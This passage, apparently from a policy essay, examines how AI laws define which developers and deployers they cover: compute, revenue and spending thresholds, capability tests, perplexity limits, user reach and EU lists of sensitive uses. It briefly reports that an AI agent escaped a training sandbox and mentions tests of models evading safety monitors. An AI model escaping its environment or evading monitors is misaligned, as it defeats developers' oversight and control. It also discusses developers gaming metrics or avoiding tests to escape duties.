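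Dune has the opposite problem. It has almost no sales of its own, but California's definition of an affiliate, as CounselStack reproduces it, includes any company that controls the developer, so the carmaker's $60 billion in revenue counts. This makes sense if revenue measures the ability to pay, because the parent can pay for an audit. But the parent's revenue has nothing to do with the model. If the carmaker sold Dune to investors who owned no other business, the heavier duties could lapse the following year while the same model kept running.

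The spending threshold alone does not cover Dune, because it trained a frontier model for much less than $1 billion. The legislature could lower the threshold to $300 million a year, which would cover Dune, other second-tier developers, and a number of firms that have never trained anything near the frontier.

A $1 billion threshold would already cover Cobalt, which has no model above 10²⁶ FLOP but spends enough on many smaller ones. Covering it may be justified. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and that SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. A company with a billion-dollar research budget can produce such a model without a giant training run, and a spending test would already cover the company when it did. The test would need to define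 research spending carefully, because Cobalt would have good reason to classify as much of its research as possible as work on specialised tools.

Compute alone and compute combined with training spending give identical results, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP currently costs more than $100 million at plausible prices, but that will change. If computing became 60 percent cheaper and Dune did the same work each year, its training spending would fall to $88 million and ARI's rule would no longer cover it. This may be what ARI intends, since it wants its blueprint to apply to only a handful of well-resourced developers.

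### AND, OR and tiers

When a legislature adds a second condition to a rule, joining it with AND can only remove developers from coverage, while joining it with OR can only add them. AND therefore suits a legislature mainly worried about burdening harmless companies, and OR suits one mainly worried about missing dangerous ones. A rule that applies to developers above either a compute threshold or a research spending threshold would cover all four hypothetical developers.

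A rule can also nest an "or" test inside an "and" test. Suppose it requires 10²⁶ FLOP and either $500 million in revenue or $100 million in training spending. It covers Aster through its spending, covers Birch and Dune through either revenue or spending, and leaves out Cobalt. Anthropic's June framework has the same structure, with AI revenue or research spending as the alternatives, but its compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Cobalt would pass that threshold, so its coverage would depend on its AI revenue or research spending.

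Tiers make the choice matter less, because a developer that falls short of the money test has lighter duties instead of none. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Large frontier developers would publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. For the very large ones, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Birch, with about $18 billion in revenue and $12 billion in spending over 36 months, would be in the top tier. Dune would join the large developers after three years at its present rate of spending. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, said it recognises "that not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

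### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models, often comes up in discussions of small developers. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations cited it to argue that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". The committee listed DeepSeek's R1 as one of four modern frontier models, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

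However, R1 does not meet the law's definition of a frontier model. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. At six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Even if the further training to make R1 had doubled that total, it would have stayed below both thresholds. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research.

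The letter's example is therefore a poor one. SB 53 would not have covered R1 even without a revenue threshold, because R1 fell below the compute threshold. DeepSeek is good evidence against relying on compute, but weak evidence on whether the revenue threshold should be $100 million or $500 million. The letter also said that the bill applied to models above the compute threshold only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooks the bill's lower tier.

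More recent counts give similar results. No open-weight start-up from China or Europe appears on Epoch AI's May 2026 list of models above 10²⁶ FLOP or on Chen Yuli's list of companies that Anthropic's draft would cover, though outsiders' estimates could have missed one.

The revenue threshold will matter more once a company that publishes its model weights trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Such a company may have little revenue because it gives its main product away, and under California's law it would then owe only the short report and incident reports. That is too little for the risk, because nobody can recall published weights.

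A later draft statute by Ball sets a threshold of 25 million American users a month on average, which would identify popular products that earn little. But the count covers people who use the developer's own system, so it would probably leave out those who run a downloaded copy elsewhere.

### Should start-ups get a high line?

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a high spending threshold mainly because it spares start-ups and saves officials' time. Anthropic made a similar case for SB 53's revenue threshold in its letter to the committee, saying the exempt companies were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not bear unnecessary burdens.

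Small companies in general are unlikely to reach the frontier, but SB 53 applies its revenue threshold only to companies that have already trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The case for exempting the smaller companies in that group therefore has to rest on the cost of compliance, not on their low odds of reaching the frontier.

For now the cost argument is weak as well. Suppose a framework, risk assessments and a yearly audit cost a developer $5 million a year. That is less than 4 percent of the price of a $140 million training run and less than 1 percent of what Aster spends on training. Investors who can fund the training can also fund compliance, so revenue is a bad measure of what an investor-funded company can afford.

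The argument will get stronger as training gets cheaper. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $15 million, the same compliance bill would add a third to that cost, and a university group or a young company might give up. A threshold based on spending would work better here than one based on revenue, because it exempts developers with little money while still covering well-funded ones that lack customers.

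A cheap model can still be dangerous. Newsom made this argument against SB 1047, and the trade associations' letter made much the same point. The associations represent some of the largest technology companies, which have an obvious interest in having smaller rivals regulated too, but they are right about the risk. Incident reports and tests for dangerous abilities cost far less than ongoing supervision, so a legislature could require them of every developer above the compute threshold and use monetary thresholds only for the expensive duties. California already does this for incident reports but not for tests.

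Combining company size with compute would still leave out a twenty-person company with a dangerous virology model. Any combination that covered it would also cover thousands of harmless firms.

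## Using tests of what a model can do

The twenty-person company with a dangerous virology model escapes rules based on compute or money because it uses little of either. A legislature could cover it by testing the model and attaching heightened obligations to any model that shows a dangerous ability.

The case for using such tests grew stronger on December 4, 2026, when the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. EconoTimes had put the leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP. If McCandlish's totals include all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the state laws count, some of the world's most capable models are not "frontier models" under the laws of California,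 New York or Illinois. Anthropic might still be a large frontier developer because of one bigger model, but the law would not require a report when it released the others.

Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score, lets researchers estimate how much progress comes from better training methods and how much from more compute. A capability test doesn't require this estimate, because it measures what a model can do regardless of how the developer achieved it.

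### What a capability test needs

A legislature that uses a test as a scope rule has to decide what tasks the model faces, what result counts as a pass, who runs the test and when.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example of a test for biological weapons risk. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers' safety frameworks state in advance which model abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards.

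Setting the pass mark is difficult. Suppose 5 of 100 novices succeed using only the internet, and 15 of another 100 succeed with the model's help. The model has tripled the success rate but raised it by only ten percentage points. A rule covering any model that at least doubles the success rate would include it, but a rule requiring a gain of 20 points would not. With only 20 people in each group, the same rates would mean one success against three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

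Tests also become less useful as models improve. Researchers published MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model then, GPT-3, scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score can hardly exceed 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A law that relied on MMLU to identify the leading models would no longer work.

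It matters less that more models pass a test over time if the law targets a fixed danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is just as dangerous when twenty other models can do the same. But the number of covered developers would keep growing, and the regulator would need enough staff to oversee them all.

The developer knows the model best and can test it at any time, but it has an interest in the result. Government testers are more independent, but they need access to the model, skilled staff and, for some tasks, security clearance. The test date also matters because results go out of date when the developer retrains the model.

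### The classified test in the June 2026 executive order

The American government has tried one version of this. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave several agencies until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. The agencies must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and codebreaking agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The definition does not use compute or revenue.

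The rest of the scheme is voluntary for developers. They may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, they may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help to choose those partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. Officials are also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models for defence, where appropriate.

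The virology company would still not be covered, because the test measures only cyber ability. The designation is also less voluntary than the rest. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that developers face "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives developers no right they could enforce in court.

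The complaint has limited force while the label carries no duties, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later attached duties to it. Lawyers have noticed this possibility. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as "voluntary in form", and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

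The test was still not public after the August deadline. The order does not require the agencies to publish the benchmark, the pass mark or the names of covered models, so outsiders cannot easily judge how officials use them. ARI claimed in its August blueprint that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim needs better evidence, because the blueprint's summary names no model, agency or date, and ARI is campaigning to replace the current system with fixed rules. If officials have stopped releases, this order did not give them the power to do so. They may have relied on informal pressure, which a company that depends on government goodwill would find hard to resist.

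### Perplexity as a measure of ability

In late September 2026, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since argued that a measure called perplexity could help the companies write the common standards they promised.

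Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a text has four tokens, and model A gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying these gives about 0.0156, and the fourth root of that, a kind of average, is about 0.354. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, or about 2.83. Model A's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each step. Model B gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 at every step, which is a lower perplexity of 2, so it predicted the text better.

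Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call log-perplexity or loss. This loss is 1.04 for model A and 0.69 for model B.

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own log-perplexity figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the average probability that a model gave the right token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model at 0.76, which looks like a small gain for such a large change in what the models could do.

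Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that most other training methods only harness it. On this view, evaluators should track how well the model predicts text, which perplexity measures. Perplexity also avoids some problems of ordinary benchmarks. Testers can use any fresh text, so they do not run out of questions, and the developer has the result as soon as pre-training ends.

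Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

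The proposal concerns how far companies may go, but a legislature could use the same number to decide who is covered, for example by including any developer with a model below 0.8. Choosing the number would be guesswork. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki forecasts that further transformative abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

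### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure, published his own company's loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but thought it was a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss measures only pre-training, not reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

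| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A law that covered every model with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was more capable. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. thezvi noticed that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

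Caputo raised a similar objection to compute thresholds in early 2025, when companies were turning from larger pre-training runs to models that reason before they answer. Pre-training has since started to improve quickly again, so loss would track progress better in 2026 than it would have in 2024. A legislature cannot know how well loss will track progress when its law takes effect.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some idea of how much progress a fixed perplexity threshold would miss. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. Ability at a fixed perplexity therefore grew about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent.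 Ivanov doubts how well this carries over to the leading closed models. The true figure could also be higher if a law imposed obligations on models with low perplexity, because developers would put more effort into other ways of improving ability.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily cheat. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that changes to training could make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every Z, and a single zero makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite, though the model might be brilliant at everything else. Companies have a reason to score as high as they can on most benchmarks, but a scope rule gives them a reason to score low, because a low score spares them the duties.

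Kaplan also worries that limits on pre-training would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach a model to act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The incentive to make this shift would be weaker under a scope rule than under a limit, because crossing the threshold would bring paperwork and audits rather than a halt.

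Losses are also hard to compare across developers, because each developer measures loss on its own data and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 3.6 on the same 12-character text. If one splits the text into three tokens and the other into four, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.9, so the second looks much better even though they predict the text equally well. The loss per character is 0.3 for both. A government tester could solve this by running every model on the same secret text and using a common unit, much as Ivanov did, but developers would have to give the tester their models as they were before reinforcement learning.

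Kaplan would track loss, a score for the finished model's general ability, results from tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures.

He observes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. This suggests that a legislature could use a low loss, which is good evidence that a model is capable, to bring the model within a rule's scope, but should never use a high loss to exclude one.

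### Lists of dangerous traits

General scores indicate danger only indirectly, so a legislature could instead name the abilities it considers dangerous. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of the "precursor" traits it lists. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

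A trait list is better than a single score at covering a model that is dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest. But a trait such as "can carry out a cyberattack" is a matter of degree. Many existing models can find a flaw in a badly written website, but far fewer can break into a power company. Unless the law also sets tasks and a pass mark for each trait, a court or an agency has to set them later, and until then a developer cannot tell whether it is covered. Vagueness does more harm in a ban than in a reporting law, because it could make a company's main product illegal.

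ARI also lists dangerous abilities, but it uses them for a different purpose. Its blueprint names five fields that each covered developer's framework must address:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control

For each one, the developer must state the test results or model behaviour that would require it to act. Coverage depends on compute and spending, at least at first. ARI wants the regulator, with help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to adopt a capability-based definition once it has a workable one.

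### Late results and missing tests

Test results come too late to trigger duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights, or for a developer to know beforehand whether the law will apply. The delay also matters for safety. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

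Developers can shorten the delay by testing saved copies of a model while training continues. They can also measure ability long before release. Kaplan's charts, for example, include scores for internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. A law could therefore require testing at the end of pre-training, or before staff begin to use the model, and again after large changes.

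Secrecy is easier to justify than Koopman suggests. If officials published the tasks, developers could train their models to fail them, and some tasks would show attackers what to try. But an agency can keep the tasks secret while publishing the subjects, the scoring method and the pass mark. It can also give developers their own results and let them challenge those results before a reviewer with security clearance. The June order guarantees none of these safeguards, which would be essential for a test that carried legal duties.

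Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more serious problem that a rule based on test results rewards developers for not testing. A developer that never checks whether its model can help with a pathogen has no alarming result and so no heightened obligations, while a more careful rival that finds the ability must publish a framework and pay for audits. A developer might also test a little, choose easy conditions and stop once the model passes as harmless. Small firms could most easily excuse this, because a proper study with novices is expensive and takes weeks.

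Even when benchmark scores are honest, two models with the same score may differ greatly at real work. Many benchmark questions are short and have a single correct answer, whereas a real project can take days and depend on judgement. Suppose two models tie on a general index, but one finishes 80 percent of long tasks and the other finishes 40 percent. A scope rule based on the index would treat them the same.

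### Requiring tests above a compute filter

The usual way to stop developers from avoiding obligations by not testing their models is to require tests of every model above a compute threshold, which serves as a first filter. The test results then determine only which further duties apply. ARI's plan for government tests and company examinations would also close this loophole.

This only works if the filter catches the right models. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that many of the strongest models of 2026 would have fallen below ARI's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the threshold on a fixed cycle, but the threshold has to start well below the models it is meant to catch. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP would be safer. Epoch counts only 18 to 33 known models above it, few enough for a government team to test, though the forecast of 165 by the end of 2028 would strain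 such a team.

Testing in stages would keep the cost down. Officials could start with automated tests and a standard perplexity measurement, which are cheap, and reserve studies with human volunteers for models that do well on these. The light duties would apply to every model above the filter, and the expensive ones, such as yearly audits, only to models that had shown a dangerous ability. A developer with a large but harmless model would then pay for little more than a few days of testing.

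The virology company still escapes the obligations because its model never reaches the filter. A legislature needs another way to cover the company, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below the EU's threshold, but officials would first have to learn that the model existed.

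## Covering deployers by reach and by sector

Testing a model shows what it can do, but not where people will use it. The same language model may write a newsletter for one company and screen loan applications for another. Rules based on compute, revenue or test results don't cover the companies that decide how to use a model, unless they also train models. Legislatures that want to place heightened obligations on deployers usually select them by reach, meaning how many people or businesses rely on a service, or by sector, meaning the kind of work the deployer does with AI.

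### What a deployer controls

A bank that screens loan applications with AI decides which applications the system handles, whether a clerk reviews the refusals, and how a rejected applicant can complain. The model's developer may not know the bank is using it. If a law requires a competent person to check the refusals, only the bank can comply.

But the bank usually rents access over the internet, so it has neither the weights nor the training data, and the developer may replace the model with a newer version. The bank therefore could not meet a duty to guarantee that the model has no hidden bias, but it can meet duties about what it observes, such as the information it feeds in, the model's answers, and what happens to the applicants.

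American law already puts much of the responsibility on deployers. The law firm McGuireWoods expects regulators and courts to judge a lender or healthcare provider that relies on an AI tool mainly by its own decisions, controls and statements. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have left this in place, because it barred states from regulating how companies develop models but not how anyone uses them. But general law mostly applies after the harm has happened, and a rejected loan applicant first has to find out that the system made a mistake. Heightened obligations would make the lender look for mistakes beforehand.

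### Ways of counting reach

Reach can mean monthly users, business customers or the number of other services that depend on a product. A company can rank high on one measure and low on another.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an AI-written article, because otherwise every internet user would count towards every major model. The definition suits chatbots better than a bank's lending system, since loan applicants never type anything into it. For many deployers, a better measure would be the number of people their systems make decisions about.

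Business customers are easy to count from invoices, but they vary widely in size. If one developer sells a model to 8,000 companies with 10,000 customers each, a fault could affect up to 80 million people. Another developer may sell to 12,000 self-employed translators. A threshold of 10,000 business customers would cover only the second developer.

Dependence is the number of services that would stop or go wrong if a given service failed, and how quickly they could switch to another. It is closest to the harm that legislators worry about, but it is also the hardest to measure, because only the customers know what they use the service for and what they would do without it.

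To measure how many people use a model, Röttger and colleagues would count registered users who send it more than a set number of requests a month, or internet addresses where a service needs no registration. They reject download counts, which do not show actual use, and surveys, because few people know which version of a model they are using. The figures therefore have to come from the companies that run the models.

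The study proposes that every company giving enough people access to general-purpose models report its monthly users for each model to the regulator, which would add up the figures. If forty companies hosted copies of the same downloadable model, the regulator would count their users together, but copies that individuals run for themselves would not count. The study expects the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of companies. It expects the threshold for treating a model's reach as a source of systemic risk to be much higher, probably in the millions.

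### The 45 million line and ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, has the best-tested reach threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the threshold must change if the EU's population grows or shrinks by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level. By late 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million, or about 0.6 percent.

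Companies publish their user counts every six months, and officials can ask how they calculated the figures. The Commission then designates each service individually, and the service has four months to comply. The Commission revokes a designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

The test covers new companies quickly. The online marketplace Temu opened in the EU in April 2023, and the Commission designated it in May 2024. Temu later reported about 93.7 million monthly users. Enforcement took longer. Two years after designation, the Commission fined Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products.

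The Commission took longer to designate ChatGPT, although the service's declared user numbers were far above the threshold throughout the assessment. Euronews (2025) reported in October that the Commission had begun assessing the service after OpenAI published new figures showing about 120 million EU users for its search function. The Commission designated it ten months later, on August 31, 2026, when the declared figure was 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts Google Search at 364 million and Bing at 119 million.

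Classifying ChatGPT was harder, because the DSA's top tier contains only online platforms, which spread other people's content to the public, and online search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a question.

That reasoning leaves a gap. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people are only those who use the search function, whereas most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat. The Commission has not clearly settled whether the chat function has duties of its own. OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably one. A chatbot that never searched the web and published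 nothing from other people might stay outside the top tier however many users it had.

ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated in its own right. Before that, in January 2026, the Commission had opened an investigation into the role of xAI's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X, which was already a designated platform.

From January 2027, the DSA requires OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses, including those to minors, elections, public security and users' mental well-being. OpenAI must also pay for yearly independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a register of its advertisements. These duties apply to whoever runs the service, so a company that built an equally popular search chatbot on a rented model would have them too. The DSA therefore covers large deployers as well as developers that run their own products.

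### The 10,000 business users in the AI Act

The EU AI Act uses reach for a different purpose. The Commission can consider it when deciding whether to classify a general-purpose model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. Under Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. The number of registered end-users is also a factor, but the annex sets no threshold for it.

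Making a model available to 10,000 businesses does not bring any duties by itself. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that the Commission would still have to weigh this against other criteria, such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. That is sensible because the threshold is very low. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is fewer than one in 3,000. Because the model only has to be available to them, a mediocre model in a large cloud company's catalogue could pass the threshold without many people using it.

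The word "registered" causes the opposite error. Nobody has to register to run a model from downloaded weights, so thousands of businesses could depend on a model whose developer has recorded almost no business users. Röttger and colleagues propose monthly reports that would partly fix this, but they leave open whether the AI Act allows officials to demand such reports.

The duties that follow from classification are also poorly suited to risks that come from reach. Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice singled out four risks, all from advanced capabilities, and mentioned discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as further risks to consider. A developer whose model was classified because of its popularity would therefore have to protect the weights and test for weapons risks, which would do little about a political slant in the model's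 answers. They consider most of the duties general enough to cover bias as well. The wording is that general, but a company looking for the cheapest way to comply could leave bias out.

Both EU thresholds leave out ordinary deployers. The DSA threshold covers a few dozen services, and the business-user threshold puts duties on the model's developer, not on the 10,000 businesses that use the model.

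### One fault, many people

A small fault does much more harm in a popular service. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about a medicine once in every 100,000 answers. If 159.1 million people each ask one such question a month, about 1,590 of them get dangerous advice each month. With 10,000 users, one person gets dangerous advice about every ten months. Testing the model would not reveal this difference, because the model is the same in both cases.

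Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. If a widely used model tends to produce arguments against AI regulation when asked about it, or puts gender stereotypes into the stories it writes, each conversation has little effect, but millions of them could shift opinion. This can happen in ordinary use, and the model need not be especially capable. Röttger and colleagues judge these harms less severe than those from frontier capabilities but almost certainly already happening.

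They also conclude that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. This is more convincing for biased answers than for agents that read email and run programs on users' computers. If an attacker found a way to take over a popular agent, every user would be exposed, and a fault that would be a nuisance in a small product could stop work in thousands of offices at once.

Reach is a very poor measure of the risk of rare, severe misuse. The twenty-person virology company might have fifty customers, and one of them would be enough to cause a disaster. Lowering the threshold to fifty customers would not help, because the rule would then cover nearly the whole software industry. Reach also misses deployers that make very serious decisions about a few people. A regional emergency service that uses AI to decide which ambulance goes first may affect only a few hundred thousand people, but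 a mistake can kill one of them.

### Lists of sensitive uses

A list of uses can cover the ambulance service without counting anyone. The EU AI Act calls the AI systems on its lists "high-risk", which is a separate category from models with systemic risk. Annex III of the Act covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising faces
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment and the management of workers
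- essential services and benefits, such as credit, health insurance, emergency calls and emergency triage
- policing
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The list describes particular uses within each area. A university is using a high-risk system if it marks exams with AI, but not if it plans the canteen menu with AI. AI can also count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a medical device or a lift.

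The company that sells a high-risk system has most of the duties, including risk management, technical documentation and checks before sale. Deployers have fewer duties, none of which requires them to understand how the model works internally. They must use the system according to its instructions (Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*), put trained people in charge of overseeing it, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appears dangerous. They must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

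These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them days before through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that were not ready. Each listed use needs its own standards before anyone can comply, and these take longer to write than the list itself.

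The same amendments narrowed the list's coverage of AI in products. A system now counts as a safety component only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure could endanger them. AI that makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not count unless a malfunction would be dangerous. This removes many trivial cases, but it also gives makers some control over whether their systems count, since they write the statement of each system's purpose.

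Lists of critical infrastructure instead select organisations. The NIS2 directive covers a sufficiently large water company for everything that affects its networks and information systems, with or without AI. Annex III covers the company's AI only where it is a safety component in running the water supply. Both laws could therefore apply to an AI system that adjusts chlorine levels, but only NIS2's cybersecurity duties apply to one that answers billing questions.

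Assigning AI duties by both sector and use works better than relying on either alone. Listing only sectors would make a hospital assess the AI that schedules its cleaners, and listing only uses would treat a village surgery much like the largest hospital in the country. A legislature could base duties on use and add heavier ones, such as an outside audit, for the organisations whose failure would hurt the most people.

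### A small firm's job advertisement

Critics of lists of uses mainly object that they cover trivial cases. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection to the impact assessments in Texas's HB 1709, which apply to AI-assisted decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. They argue that rules on uses can burden AI development as much as rules on models, and often more, because compliance costs discourage businesses from adopting AI at all.

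Suppose the owner of a ten-person firm asks a chatbot to shorten a job advertisement for a bookkeeper and suggest three websites for posting it. The choice of websites affects who hears about the job, and the wording may put some people off, so a cautious lawyer could say that AI has influenced an employment decision. The firm might then need an impact assessment that takes longer to write than the advertisement. The owner would probably go back to doing these tasks by hand, with no benefit to the applicants.

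The EU's list comes close to this example, because its recruitment entry includes systems that place targeted job advertisements. However, the AI Act exempts systems that only do a narrow procedural task, polish something a person has already written or prepare for a decision that someone else makes, unless they profile people. The chatbot's help with wording should qualify for the exemption. A tool that studies people's online behaviour and shows the advertisement only to some of them would not, because it profiles people. A woman of fifty whom the tool excludes cannot complain about an advertisement she never sees. Companies that rely on the exemption must still register their systems, though the 2026 amendments simplified the form.

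HB 1709 never became law. Texas instead passed a narrower act that mainly forbids certain intentional abuses and leaves out the general duty on private companies to write impact assessments.

The complaint is a good argument against broad wording but a weaker one against lists. Duties on deployers make most sense where a decision affects the health or livelihood of someone who did not choose the AI. A customer who dislikes a chatbot's film recommendations can ignore them, but an applicant whom software has rejected for forty jobs may not know that software was involved. The developer's tests would not reveal the fault if it lies in the criteria the employers entered. Only the employer can review the rejections to see who is being excluded. A rule could spare the bookkeeper's firm by applying only when a system ranks, rejects or scores people, and by requiring only a short checklist from the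 smallest firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is compatible with covering deployers by reach and by sector. It concerns frontier developers, and they do not consider how to regulate narrower systems, such as those that process insurance claims. They also accept that harmful uses of AI may need new laws.

### Critical suppliers

When thousands of deployers rely on the same few suppliers, no single deployer can deal with the shared risk. A small bank cannot realistically inspect Amazon's data centres or persuade Microsoft to change its security. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, therefore also lets financial supervisors oversee the most important technology suppliers directly.

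Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts, showing who supplies it and which of its functions depend on the service. National supervisors pass these registers to the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, which combine them to see which suppliers the sector depends on. They decide whether a supplier is critical by four criteria:

- how badly financial services across the EU would suffer if the supplier had a large-scale failure, given the number of its financial customers and the size of their assets
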